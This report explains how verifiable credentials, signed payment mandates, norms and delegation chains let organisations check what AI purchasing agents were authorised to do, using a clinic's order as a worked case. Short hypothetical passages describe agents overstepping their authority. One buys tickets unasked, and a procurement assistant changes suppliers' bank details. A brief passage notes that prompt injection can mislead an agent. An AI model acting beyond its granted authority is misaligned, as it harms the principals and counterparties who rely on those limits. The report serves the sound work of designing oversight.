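# Encoding Credentials, Norms and Contracts So That Autonomous Agents Can Be Held to Them

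## The task and a worked case

An autonomous agent is a program that chooses and takes actions on someone's behalf. It may search a catalogue, write to a seller, place an order or pay a bill, often without anyone approving each step. Other organisations that deal with the agent need a way to tell what it was allowed to do and whether it kept to the rules, without relying on its owner's word. Researchers and companies try to provide this by writing permissions, rules and agreements in a form a computer can check. Their methods come from computer security, logic and law, and from some thirty years of research on groups of interacting software agents.

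The need is greater for agents built on large language models than for ordinary software. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) writes that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". An engineer can read a fixed program before release to find out how it will treat an over-budget order, but a language-model agent works out what to do while it runs, so there is no finished plan to read in advance. Foster also separates capability from authority. Being able to spend money or delete a database does not give an agent authority to do so for every goal it pursues. On this account, authority belongs to the relation between the agent and the party it acts for, so inspecting the agent alone won't show whether it has authority.

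### Terms

The *principal* is the person or organisation an agent acts for. In this report, *agent* means only software, although the older literature often includes people. In Noriega's *Regulating Virtual Interactions*, for example, humans and programs take part in the same electronic auction.

A *domain* here always means an organisation or system that issues claims and sets rules on its own authority, such as a hospital, a bank or an online marketplace. *Policy Modeling and Reasoning in Sociotechnical Systems*, a research seminar report by De Vos, Fornara and colleagues, uses the word in two other senses, for the type of data item to which a property may apply and for a practical setting such as customs.

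A *claim* is a statement about a subject, for example "this agent may spend up to €1,000 per order". A *credential* is a set of claims made by one domain, the issuer. It is verifiable if it carries proof that the issuer made it and that nobody has altered it since. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a standards body, publishes a widely cited data model for verifiable credentials. A verifiable credential can establish who is acting and with what authority, but *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that the agent's reliability needs separate evidence.

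A *norm* is a rule that obliges, forbids, permits or empowers a party under stated conditions. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, call norms soft constraints because an agent can break one and the system must then deal with the breach. A speed limit is a norm, whereas an engine limiter that prevents speeding is a mechanism. A *contract* is a set of norms that two or more parties have agreed to, with rules for changing and ending it. The *event log* is a timestamped record of what happened, which a program can use to compute each norm's status.

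### Three separate checks

Holding an agent to something requires knowing what authority it had, which rule bound it at the time, and whether it followed that rule. An agent can pass any two of these checks and fail the third. The following example, which adds a booking agent for the traveller to a case from De Vos and colleagues, shows how this can happen. Two researchers are travelling to the same meeting in Germany. One works at Utrecht University, where staff must take the train to any city less than 700 km away. The other works at the University of São Paulo, where staff must fly economy class.

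Suppose the Utrecht researcher has asked her agent only to look up connections, but it buys a train ticket. The train rule applied to the trip and the purchase complies with it, but the agent had no authority to buy the ticket.

Now suppose she did authorise a purchase, and the agent buys an economy-class flight because it has São Paulo's travel rules on file. The agent had authority and followed those rules, but they apply to her colleague and have never applied to her.

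The agent may also be allowed to buy and have the right rule, but break it by booking a flight because the fare is low. Only its conduct is then at fault. In *Agentifying Agentic AI*, Dignum and Dignum (2025) describe a similar lapse: a language model books sensible flights for one conference, but for the next it picks a return flight on the morning of the last day because that flight is on sale. They argue that good past bookings don't guarantee that the next one will be good.

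It is easy to check an agent's authority incompletely. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes identity binding, which establishes who acts for whom, from delegation, which limits the authority passed to the agent. Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, argues that neither proof of identity nor delegation is enough to show that a specific request is authorised. A principal may have delegated a broad class of operations, but whether a given request is permitted still depends on the resource it touches, the circumstances, the version of the policy in force and the time.

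The second check is worth keeping separate from the third because the parties to a dispute need to know whether an agent complied with a rule or the rule's conditions were not met. Logically, the two checks can be merged, since a rule and its conditions form a single conditional sentence, and an agent conforms to that sentence whenever the conditions are false. But under the rule "pay after delivery", the merged check would give the same result for a buyer who received the goods and paid as for a buyer who is still waiting for the goods. Neither has broken the rule, but the first has discharged a debt, while the second may still come to owe one.

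There is also a practical reason. Different parties tend to hold different pieces of the evidence, and these tend to change at different times. Each answer needs its own date because a principal can withdraw an agent's authority on Monday and a marketplace can amend its rules on Tuesday, while the log of the agent's actions on those days stays the same.

### Where the methods come from

In a 1993 passage quoted by Boella and colleagues, Meyer and Wieringa complained that specifications of computer systems often ruled out illegal behaviour, when designers also needed to specify what should happen if it occurred. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, offered a way to do this. Other groups, working on open systems, borrowed the idea of an institution from human society. Arcos, Esteva and colleagues describe open systems as those whose participants are unknown in advance and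 represent different parties. A research institute near Barcelona started from the fish auction at Blanes, in Catalonia, where an auctioneer calls falling prices until a buyer says "mine". Saying this commits the buyer to pay, and the auction house makes sure beforehand that the buyer has enough credit. Noriega recounts how the institute turned the procedure into a program, Fishmarket, and later into MASFIT, a production system through which software agents bid for absent buyers in several ports at once. In the institute's electronic institutions, every agent had a "governor" attached, a program under the institution's control that let only permitted messages through, so that no agent could break a convention. Boella and colleagues, who organised a symposium on normative multi-agent systems in April 2005, instead defined their field as one in which agents can decide whether to follow the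 norms, and the system has to watch them and apply sanctions. Preventing violations and detecting them are still the two basic approaches.

Language-model agents that act across organisations have revived the old questions. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that the established definition of a normative multi-agent system does not fit them, because it presupposes a cognitive mechanism designed by the experimenter, whereas a language model's mechanisms may be unknown. That objection is strong against simulations of how agents internalise norms, but much weaker against work that judges outward conduct, since Boella and colleagues state that their definition presumes nothing about an agent's inner workings, and Noriega assumes little more than that participants can communicate. *Institutional AI* (2026) accordingly builds on ISLANDER and AMELI, the Barcelona institute's tools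 for specifying and running an institution, respectively. *Agent Contracts* (2026) also keeps the older vocabulary, treating a budget as a prohibition and a quality threshold as an obligation, but it drops sanctions on the agent because developers typically create such an agent for one task and then discard it, leaving nobody to punish. Industry has meanwhile concentrated on payment. *Provable Authority* (2026) lists Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which records a user's approval in signed mandates, the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and Stripe, which standardises checkout, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which authenticates agents to merchants. These protocols mainly address authority and identity. Rules had received less attention by late 2025, when Dignum and Dignum compared the older tradition with current agent systems and marked norms, institutions and roles as "not modeled"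 in the latter.

De Vos and colleagues report on a seminar that brought together 36 participants from universities and industry at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer-science centre in Germany, from 29 June to 4 July 2025. The communities involved work on different parts of the problem. Semantic Web researchers develop formats that fix the meaning of data for machines. Knowledge representation supplies rules, logic programming and deontic logic, and legal informatics supplies formal models of law. Privacy and security specialists contribute expertise in access control, and multi-agent systems researchers study how independent agents deal with one another. The seminar gave them a shared concept, the *policy*, which is an explicit, machine-processable statement that guides an autonomous party's decisions and links a norm to the mechanism that carries it out.

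Despite the agreement on the object, one of the four working groups, which discussed terminology, found that people view the same system differently and so lack a consensus on what counts as misusing it. Another examined frameworks for building language-model agents, including LangGraph and CrewAI. It judged that mainstream designs coordinate agents too rigidly, through fixed task graphs, and lack support for representing norms, reasoning about them and communicating about them.

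### The clinic's order

Examples in this field are often set in health care. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient who belongs to a clinic in one country and asks for a vaccination in another, under eligibility rules that change as new variants appear. The scenario shows how many organisations one request can involve. An invented purchase between two parties is easier to follow in full, and it still involves a credential, a contract and a log.

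A clinic lets its agent order from a list of suppliers, within two spending limits, and forbids it to delegate the task. The agent buys 90 boxes from a supplier. Days are counted from the date of the order.

| Record | Item | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | Permitted sellers | Suppliers on the clinic's list |
| Credential | Limit per order | €1,000 |
| Credential | Limit per month | €3,000 |
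| Credential | Onward delegation | Not allowed |
| Contract | Goods and price | 90 boxes at €10, €900 in all |
| Contract | Delivery | By day 10 |
| Contract | Acceptance or rejection | Within 2 days of delivery |
| Contract | Payment | Within 5 days of acceptance |
| Contract | Late delivery | Price falls by 2% a day, up to 10% |
| Contract | Order data | Supplier may not pass them on |
| Event log | Delivery | Day 12 |
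| Event log | Acceptance | Day 13 |
| Event log | Payment | €864 on day 19 |

The clinic is the principal and the domain that issues the credential. The supplier is a separate domain, with its own records and no access to the clinic's. The contract requires the clinic to pay, even if the agent makes the transfer, and the supplier to deliver on time and keep the order data confidential.

Some of these terms are much harder to check than others. Anyone with the credential and the order can compare €900 with the limit per order. The monthly limit depends on the agent's other purchases, which the supplier cannot see. *Provable Authority* would handle both limits before the purchase goes through, by reserving the amount against the agent's remaining allowance.

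Unlike the other terms, the price cut applies only after the supplier has missed a deadline. On this order it is €18 for each late day, up to a maximum of €90 after five days. The log has no entry about the order data, and a supplier that passed the data on would be unlikely to record it.

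## Writing a credential that states what an agent may do

So far the clinic's supplier list, its two spending limits and its ban on delegation exist only in the clinic's records. The supplier needs them in a file that its software can read, with proof that the clinic wrote it. The W3C's data model for verifiable credentials defines the general structure of such a file. Version 2.0 became a W3C Recommendation, the consortium's name for a finished standard, on 15 May 2025.

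### The fields

*Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025) describes two parties besides the issuer. The holder keeps and presents the credential, and the verifier checks it. The holder is usually also the subject, although a parent can hold a child's credentials. The clinic's agent is both holder and subject, and the supplier is the verifier.

Issuers write the file in JSON, a text format made of named fields. The `issuer` field identifies who is making the claims, often through a decentralized identifier (DID), which a verifier can use to find the issuer's public keys. `credentialSubject` contains the subject's identifier and the claims, which are properties with values. In the specification's example, Pat has the property `alumniOf` with the value Example University. `validFrom` and `validUntil` set the period of validity, and `credentialStatus` gives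 the location where a verifier can check whether the issuer has withdrawn the credential. The proof is a digital signature, which the issuer can embed in the file, next to the identifier of the key that made it, or apply by wrapping the whole file in a signed envelope. Either way, any later change to the file makes the signature check fail.

The standard has no property for a price limit or a list of sellers. Issuers have to define such terms themselves or use someone else's, and the `@context` field points to the definitions. A supplier whose software doesn't recognize the clinic's terms can confirm the signature but can't tell what the clinic allowed. Both validity dates are optional, so a credential that never expires conforms to the standard.

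Sporny and colleagues warn that a credential can pass verification and still contain false claims. Verification establishes that the issuer made the statement and stands by it, and the verifier decides by its own rules whether to rely on it. The warning matters less for a grant of authority than for a claim about someone's degree. If the clinic declares that an agent may spend up to €1,000 of the clinic's money, the declaration itself gives the agent that authority, provided that whoever signed for the clinic had the power to grant it.

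### The clinic's credential

The listing below adds a purpose and a three-month validity period to the clinic's four terms. It leaves out `@context` and the signature, and a real file could not contain the comments after the double slashes.

```
{
  "id": "urn:example:credential:4071",
  "type": ["VerifiableCredential", "PurchasingAuthority"],
  "issuer": "did:example:clinic",
  "validFrom": "2027-01-01T00:00:00Z",
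  "validUntil": "2027-03-31T23:59:59Z",
  "credentialStatus": { ... },         // where to ask about withdrawal
  "credentialSubject": {
    "id": "did:example:purchasing-agent",  // leads to the agent's key
    "actsFor": "did:example:clinic",
    "purpose": "Restocking medical supplies",   // for human readers
    "actions": ["order", "pay"],       // nothing else
    "sellers": {
      "list": "urn:example:suppliers:v12",
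      "sha256": "9f2c..."              // fingerprint of that version
    },
    "limitPerOrder": { "cents": 100000, "currency": "EUR" },
    "limitPerMonth": {
      "cents": 300000, "currency": "EUR",
      "period": "calendar-month", "timeZone": "UTC",
      "counts": "price-when-ordered"
    },
    "mayDelegate": false
  }
}
```

The `sellers` field refers to a list stored elsewhere. If the field contained only a link, anyone able to edit the list could change what the agent may do without altering the signed file. So the clinic adds a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the list's exact contents. A verifier that fetches an edited list will compute a different fingerprint from the one in the credential. The clinic therefore needs a new credential whenever it takes on a supplier.

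The monthly limit needs more explanation than the limit per order. "€3,000 a month" could mean a calendar month or any thirty days. It could also count orders or payments, and in the worked case the agent placed an order for €900 but paid €864. Had the agent already spent €2,120 that month, the total would be €3,020 counting the order price and €2,984 counting the payment. The clinic counts the price at the time of ordering because only that figure is available when the agent must decide.

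The expiry date also matters, because payment under the contract can fall due as late as day 17 even when the goods arrive on time. An order placed in the last week of March could leave the agent with a bill to pay in April and no authority to pay it, unless the clinic renews the credential.

### What the identifier refers to

An agent is software, and a copy of it is identical to the original, so nothing like the photograph on a driving licence can distinguish the two. The clinic therefore has to decide what the `id` under `credentialSubject` stands for.

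A model name would be too general, since thousands of organisations, possibly including the supplier, may run the same model. The clinic could instead name a single running instance of the program. That is precise, but the clinic would have to issue a new credential at every restart, and two instances working in parallel would each have their own €3,000 a month. By "our purchasing agent", people at the clinic probably mean the deployment, which is the model together with the instructions, tools and accounts the clinic has given it. The supplier cannot inspect a deployment from outside, but it can test for a cryptographic key by sending a random number and asking the agent to sign it. In practice, the identifier therefore leads to a key, and the clinic promises that only its purchasing deployment can use that key.

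Keeping that undertaking takes some engineering, because a key is data and can be copied as easily as the program. *AAuth-Protocol* (2026), a draft protocol for giving software clients their own identity, warns of a similar problem with API keys, the passwords that programs use, because any secret that people must copy to where a program runs will eventually end up somewhere else too. The clinic can reduce the risk by generating the key inside a hardware module or a separate signing program that never releases it. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the manual for Google's payment protocol, suggests putting ordinary, predictable code in front of the agent's key to check each signature request from the language model. Every copy of the agent would then have to pass the same check.

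The supplier cannot tell from a key, even a well-guarded one, what is using it. The clinic can replace the model overnight, and the credential stays valid although the agent may now behave quite differently. Writing the model version into the credential would fix that, but the credential would have to be reissued with every update. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), the US standards agency NIST asked industry what metadata an agent's identity should include, so there was no settled answer early that year.

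A model version is also a different kind of claim from a spending limit. "This key belongs to the clinic's purchasing agent" is a claim about identity, "this agent can read catalogues in German" is about capability, and "this agent passed a data-protection audit in March" is about compliance. "This agent may spend €1,000 per order" grants authority. Only the clinic can grant that authority, and its credential does almost nothing else. A supplier has little reason to trust the clinic's claim about the agent's German, and no reason to accept the clinic as its own auditor. Sporny and colleagues write that verifiers trust certain issuers for certain claims. Separate credentials suit this better than one large file, partly because the claims go out of date at different speeds.

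### Building on existing logins

Most organisations already run systems that decide who may log in and what they may do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes extending those systems to AI agents, so that a third party can verify that it is dealing with an agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the user has granted the permissions the action needs.

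South and colleagues propose extending two widely used standards. OAuth 2.0 lets a user give an application access to something, such as a calendar, without handing over a password. OpenID Connect adds a signed ID token, a small file in which a login provider confirms who the user is. The proposal keeps this token and adds two more. An agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limitations. A delegation token links the agent to the user and states what the user has authorised and for how long. A website can check the signatures on all three much as it checks logins today.

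This would be quick to adopt, but it inherits some weaknesses. *AAuth-Protocol* points out that each OAuth server issues its own client identifiers, so one from Google isn't recognized by GitHub. OAuth also expresses permissions as scopes, which are labels such as "purchases" that each provider defines for itself, and a supplier can't tell from the label whether €900 is too much. South and colleagues suggest translating a user's natural-language instructions into structured access rules that people can audit. The translation could be wrong, but the user can check it before the agent starts work. South and colleagues' definition also assumes a human user, so the clinic would have to delegate through a named employee with authority to buy.

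### How a signed mandate ties consent to a purchase

A credential like the clinic's covers any number of purchases, but payment companies need to know whether the customer agreed to a particular charge. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* specifies two signed mandates for this purpose. The checkout mandate, which covers what the agent is buying, goes to the merchant, and the payment mandate goes to the companies that move the money.

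Each mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate contains the limits within which an agent may buy, and a closed mandate approves one finished purchase. Suppose that the clinic's office manager wants the agent to buy the boxes while she is away:

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate, listing acceptable items, quantities and merchants, and an open payment mandate, with a maximum amount and permitted payees. Both contain the agent's public key.
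2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen run by ordinary code with no language model in it, shows her both drafts. She confirms, with a fingerprint for instance, and the surface signs them with her key. The payment mandate includes a hash of the checkout mandate, which links the two.
3. She leaves. The agent puts 90 boxes in a cart, and the supplier signs a checkout file with the items and the price of €900.
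4. The agent writes a closed version of each mandate and signs both with its own key. Each contains a hash of the supplier's checkout file and a hash of the open mandate on which it relies.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the "credential provider", typically a digital wallet. The provider checks the payee and amount against the manager's limits and releases a payment token.
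6. The agent sends this token to the supplier with the open and closed checkout mandates. The supplier checks that the hash matches its latest checkout file and that the cart is within the limits, and then starts the payment.
7. The supplier's payment processor checks that the payment mandate belongs to this checkout. The supplier and the processor each return a signed receipt, which may matter later in a dispute.

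Anyone holding these files can trace the €900 charge back to the manager's signature. If the agent changes the cart after step 4, the hashes no longer match. Someone who steals the open mandates can't use them without the agent's key. When the manager stays at her screen, the procedure is shorter, because she sees the finished cart and the trusted surface signs the closed mandates with her key.

Somebody still has to vouch for the manager's signature. In one of AP2's two models, an outside issuer has given her a digital credential, and merchants trust that issuer to make sure she consented. In the other, merchants trust the company that provides the agent, which signs for her once she has agreed. The second model is simpler to set up, but merchants must decide whether to trust each agent company separately, and each company must keep its signing key out of its own agent's reach.

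The chain of signatures proves that the manager accepted the limits, but not that she would have liked what the agent chose within them. AP2 acknowledges that prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that misleads the agent, may well lead to a bad purchase, though the limits cap the damage.

AP2 suits a card purchase in an online shop better than it suits the clinic's contract, because the closed payment mandate contains an exact amount. The clinic pays after accepting the goods, and by then the late delivery has reduced the price to €864. AP2 allows a later payment date, but the agent would probably have to wait for the supplier to sign a revised checkout before closing the mandates for it.

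Developers should also check which version of the AP2 documentation they are reading. Older documentation describes three kinds of mandate, including an "intent mandate" for purchases made in the user's absence. Version 0.2 uses open mandates for those purchases instead. Software must match a mandate's type exactly, including the version number at the end, so a file written from an old tutorial will fail.

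### The Agent Authorization Envelope

*Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)* (Kroehl, 2026) fills in what the W3C model leaves open. The envelope is a W3C credential in which the claims about the agent must come in three blocks. The `mandate` block lists permitted actions and should also name the purpose and the principal. The `constraints` block limits those actions, for example with a maximum transaction value. The `validity` block must give a start and an end time, and can restrict the envelope to a single use.

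Under the draft, a verifier that doesn't understand a constraint must reject the whole envelope unless the issuer has marked that constraint as optional. This protects the issuer but creates a problem for the clinic's monthly limit. Kroehl defines constraints for the value of one transaction, the web domains an agent may contact and the number of actions in a time window, but not for total spending. The clinic may add its own constraint, but suppliers that don't recognize it will reject the agent's envelope if it is compulsory and may ignore the limit if it is optional.

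The `mandate` block can also contain "grants", each of which attaches conditions to one kind of action. A condition can only require an exact text value, a value from a list or a whole number within a range. Kroehl keeps the language this small so that two verifiers given the same mandate and transaction must reach the same result. Conditions therefore can't depend on the current time or a running total, so the monthly limit can't be expressed in a grant.

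AP2 has a budget constraint, but it covers everything spent under one open payment mandate and never resets, so the clinic would sign a new mandate with a €3,000 budget every month. The specification also bars an agent from presenting another open mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the previous one, which is hard to reconcile with a budget meant for several successful purchases.

| Clinic's term | Kroehl's envelope | AP2 |
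|---|---|---|
| Suppliers on the list | Allowed web domains, or a list in a grant | Allowed merchants and allowed payees |
| €1,000 per order | Maximum transaction value | Amount range |
| €3,000 per month | Nothing defined | Budget for the life of a mandate |
| No onward delegation | Leave out the delegation policy | Not part of version 0.2 |
| Purpose | Free text for audit logs | No field, but a list of acceptable items |
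| Expiry | Compulsory | Optional, and as short as the task allows |

AP2 also keeps the supplier list more private. In the clinic's own credential, a supplier that fetches the list can read the names of all its competitors. AP2 replaces each entry with a hash, and the agent shows each merchant only the entry it needs to see.

### Where the standards stand

Two industry bodies are working on payments. The FIDO Alliance, known for passkeys, announced in April that it had accepted Google's AP2 and a similar Mastercard scheme, Verifiable Intent, as starting points (FIDO Alliance, 2026). Its *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* assigns the work to two groups, one for authentication and delegated authority and the other for payments. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* describes how merchants can already advertise that they accept AP2 mandates, using the Universal Commerce Protocol, which handles the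 rest of the shopping exchange.

EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for card payments, has focused on consent that lasts beyond one purchase. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a shopper who lets an agent spend $300 a month on groceries. The fourth purchase may exceed the limit even though the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. EMVCo (2026) proposes shared "Intent Services" where the parties to a payment could register what a consumer authorised and look up its current state. The clinic's monthly limit could be registered there, but the parties would have to agree on who runs the service and who may consult it. A separate EMVCo draft sets out the data for a digital payment credential, which would authenticate the cardholder. EMVCo may later work on "Know Your Agent", a set of common ways to identify the agent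 involved in a payment.

NIST's concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards can apply to agents. The project leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, according to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. For a supplier, an unfamiliar clinic's agent falls into that category, so the first results will probably help the clinic manage its own agent more than they help the supplier. NIST has since published two blog posts on the subject, neither of which is a standard. The first, in August, advised implementers to build on the identity standards they already have. The second, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October.

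| Work | Status |
|---|---|
| W3C data model 2.0 (Sporny and colleagues) | Finished standard, May 2025 |
| Authenticated delegation (South and colleagues) | Research proposal, 2025 |
| AP2 version 0.2 | Published specification, with further standardisation at FIDO |
| FIDO Alliance specifications for agents | In development, announced April 2026 |
| EMVCo framework for agentic payments | Draft of 1 September 2026, public review to 30 September |
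| EMVCo schema for digital payment credentials | Draft of 23 June 2026, feedback to 23 July |
| Booth and colleagues' concept paper for NIST | Initial public draft, 5 February 2026 |
| Kroehl's envelope | Individual draft, third version, expires 10 March 2027 |
| *AAuth-Protocol* | Individual draft, expires 7 February 2027 |

The last two are Internet-Drafts. Anyone may submit one to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, and a draft expires after six months unless its author renews it. Kroehl reports that the envelope comes from a system in production since March 2026, so the software may be more mature than the document's draft status suggests.

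### Mistakes in the writing

A valid signature does not fix a badly written permission. In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) imagines a hurried team that gives its procurement assistant an existing service account, a login meant for programs, with broad purchasing rights. Two weeks later, auditors find orders outside the category policy, contracts awarded without competition and renewals at outdated prices. The agent has also changed suppliers' bank details during a data "fix", and the finance system approved the changes automatically.

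No spending limit would have stopped the change of bank details, because the agent spent nothing. The list of permitted actions has to prevent it, and that list is easy to get wrong. Kroehl's basic vocabulary includes `write`, for creating or modifying data. An issuer might well choose `write` for an ordering agent, since an order is a new record, but this would also let the agent edit the supplier's account number. The clinic's credential uses the narrower `order` and `pay`.

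The credential would still let the agent spend €900 on wine if a listed supplier happened to sell it, because every structured field would pass. The stated purpose, "Restocking medical supplies", gives an auditor grounds to object afterwards, but the supplier's software won't act on that phrase. To block the wine in advance, the clinic would need a list of product codes like the one in AP2's checkout mandate.

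In an example from AP2's documentation, a user asks for two concert tickets, close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000. The number of tickets and the price fit into fields, but AP2 has no constraint for closeness to a stage, so no verifier can compute that limit. The agent could turn the phrase into a list of acceptable seats and have the user approve the list. Anyone who defines a new constraint for AP2 must supply the procedure for evaluating it, which is a sensible test for credentials in general. If the clinic can't write down the steps a stranger's computer would follow to decide whether a condition is met, the condition belongs in the purpose field, and the clinic shouldn't count on anyone enforcing it.

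A credential can also leave the unit of an amount unclear. AP2 defines the maximum in its amount range as a whole number of cents, yet the example beside the definition shows 100.50, apparently in dollars. The budget constraint has no stated unit, and its example reads 1000.00. A developer who copies that figure into an amount range, meaning a thousand dollars, sets a limit of ten dollars. The clinic's credential avoids this problem by naming the field `cents`.

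Each of Kroehl's grants can allow an action, hold it for approval or forbid it. To stop payments above €1,000, an issuer should allow payments from zero to €1,000 and leave out any prohibition, since a verifier refuses whatever the grants don't cover. A grant that forbids payments on the condition that the amount exceeds €1,000 would block every payment of that type, even one for €5, because a verifier that finds a matching prohibition must refuse at once, without reading its conditions. The order of grants also matters, because the verifier stops at the first grant whose conditions the payment meets. If the clinic allows payments up to €1,000 and a later grant holds those above €800 for approval, the €900 payment is allowed without approval.

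## Checking a credential before relying on it

The supplier receives the order for 90 boxes as a file signed by the agent, together with the clinic's credential. After verification, the supplier decides by its own rules whether to rely on the claims, a step that Sporny and colleagues call validation. The two steps involve six checks in total. The supplier checks the signature first because the dates in a file are unreliable if anyone could have edited it.

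### Six checks

| Check | What the supplier's software does | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Signature | Looks up the clinic's public key and tests the credential against it | Someone with the clinic's key signed exactly these contents |
| 2. Validity dates | Compares the current time with `validFrom` and `validUntil` | The clinic meant the credential to apply today |
| 3. Revocation status | Reads the record to which `credentialStatus` points | The clinic had not withdrawn the credential when it published that record |
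| 4. Control of the key | Sends a random number and tests the agent's signature on it | The presenter can use the agent's key now |
| 5. Issuer's authority | Looks for this issuer and this kind of claim among those the supplier trusts | The supplier has chosen to rely on the clinic for this |
| 6. Fit with the action | Compares the order with the permitted actions, sellers and limits | The credential covers this order, as far as the supplier can see |

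A developer can easily stop checking too early, because the algorithm that every conforming verifier must run tests only the proof and the document's structure. Sporny and colleagues count the status check as part of verification, but the algorithm has no step for it. They leave the dates to validation, because an expired credential can still be useful. In June the clinic's credential will no longer support a new order, but it will help to show that the agent had authority for an order in February. A software library can therefore report success for a credential that expired last year, and the supplier's own code has to catch the expiry.

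The random number in the fourth check stops an attacker from replaying an earlier exchange, but it doesn't stop a relay. A dishonest supplier could pass an honest supplier's number to the agent, collect the agent's signature and pose as the agent to the honest supplier. Some signature formats let the agent name the intended recipient in the text it signs, so the honest supplier can reject a response meant for someone else.

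This check also depends on the agent having its own key. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. With a shared key, passing the check would show only that one of the key's users sent the order.

For the fifth check, Sporny and colleagues give the example of a fast-food restaurant that accepts discount coupons from its chain's headquarters. The restaurant would have no reason to trust headquarters about a customer's age. The supplier similarly has to write its own list of which issuers it trusts for which claims.

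A credential can pass verification and still be false, because the issuer may be mistaken or lying. An impostor can register an identifier, call itself the clinic and issue a technically valid credential. Sporny and colleagues also describe a case in which true credentials combine into a false claim. A woman is a staff member in a university's computing department and a postgraduate student in its economics department. If the university puts each role and each department in a separate credential, she can present "Staff Member" with "Department of Economics", and both will pass.

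The clinic could make the same mistake. Suppose it lets the agent spend €1,000 on medical supplies and €5,000 on building repairs, but issues the amounts and the categories in separate credentials. The agent could then pair the larger amount with medical supplies. A limit and the purchases it applies to should stay in one credential.

### Why the supplier may accept the order

Sporny and colleagues warn against using credentials for authorisation without an accompanying framework, which their standard does not supply. Computer scientists have worked on such frameworks for decades. In 1993, Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, set out a logic for working out whether a computer should grant a request that arrives over a network. It needs three expressions:

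- "A says s" means that A has made the statement s, which can be a fact or a request. A can be a person, a machine or a cryptographic key.
- "A speaks for B" means that A is at least as powerful as B, so that whenever A says something, B says it too.
- "A controls s" means that if A says s, then s holds. It records trust in A about s.

Let K be the clinic's key, let A be the agent's key, and let s be "the clinic orders 90 boxes for €900". The supplier can then reason as follows:

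1. K says that A controls s. The signature on the credential supports this, once the supplier has confirmed that the order fits the credential's fields.
2. K speaks for the clinic. The supplier learns this by looking up the clinic's identifier.
3. Therefore the clinic says that A controls s.
4. The clinic controls whether A controls s. In plain words, the clinic decides who may order in its name. *This premise rests on trust and not on cryptography.*
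5. Therefore A controls s.
6. A says s. The signature on the order supports this.
7. Therefore s, and the supplier may treat the order as the clinic's.

No signature could establish step 4. The supplier assumes it because customers normally decide who buys for them. Step 2 can be checked only partly by arithmetic. The supplier can calculate whether K made a signature, but must rely on whoever maintains the identifier to link K to a real clinic. The impostor's credential fails at step 2 because the impostor's key is linked only to the impostor.

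The clinic could instead have said that A speaks for it. Everything signed with the agent's key would then count as the clinic's own statement, including a notice that the clinic had changed its bank account. *Calculi for Access Control*, a set of lecture slides by Abadi, mentions an optional "hand-off axiom" under which anyone may appoint someone to speak for them. The axiom makes the right to appoint part of the logic, so the supplier needn't assume it. But the supplier must still assume that the clinic controls s, and some such trust is needed however the premises are arranged.

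Abadi and colleagues' calculus leaves out timestamps and lifetimes, so the supplier has to discard expired and revoked credentials before it starts reasoning. The calculus also has no running totals. *Stateful Authorization Logic* keeps "says" and adds predicates that depend on the current state of the system, with rules for sharing US intelligence information as a case study. Such a logic could include "the agent has spent €2,000 this month" as a premise, but somebody would still have to keep the figure correct.

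*Authentication in Distributed Systems*, a companion work by Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, describes a system that puts "speaks for" into practice. Later researchers developed trust management, in which a program reads signed statements and a local policy and computes whether to grant a request. Abadi lists several of the resulting languages, including Binder, SD3 and RT, which combine access-control logic with logic programming, a style in which a program consists of facts and rules.

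In some of these systems, the party making the request finds the proof, and the other party only has to check it. Abadi describes Grey, a system at Carnegie Mellon University that replaced door keys with mobile phones. In one example, Jon wants to enter a room whose door requires proof that Mike approves. Jon's phone works out which statements would complete the proof and requests one from Mike's phone, which replies that Jon speaks for Mike's students. The clinic's agent could likewise send the seven steps with its order. If the parties later disagreed, they could look for the step that failed.

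### Chains of delegation

The clinic issued the agent's credential directly. Suppose instead that the clinic authorises its office manager to buy, she authorises the agent, and the agent tries to authorise a helper agent. Whoever makes a grant signs it, and all three grants use the clinic's supplier list.

| Grant | Limit per order | Expires | Further delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic to office manager | €5,000 | 31 December | Once |
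| Office manager to agent | €1,000 | 31 March | None |
| Agent to helper | €500 | 31 January | None |

If the agent orders €900 of boxes in January, the chain is valid because the manager was allowed to delegate once, and she gave the agent a lower limit and an earlier expiry date than her own. The chain is invalid if the helper orders €300 of boxes on the same day, because the agent had no right to delegate, even though the helper's limit and dates are narrower than the agent's. The agent may still use the helper to compare prices, as long as the agent places the order itself.

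Narrowing the authority at every link keeps a distant sub-agent from acquiring powers that the clinic never granted. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (Saavedra Martinez, 2026) makes this narrowing a condition of validity. It proposes "Delegation Grants", signed files separate from credentials, and a verification function with five inputs: the credentials, the proof of key control, the ordered chain of grants, the verifier's policy and the revocation data. The function returns true only if every check on these inputs passes.

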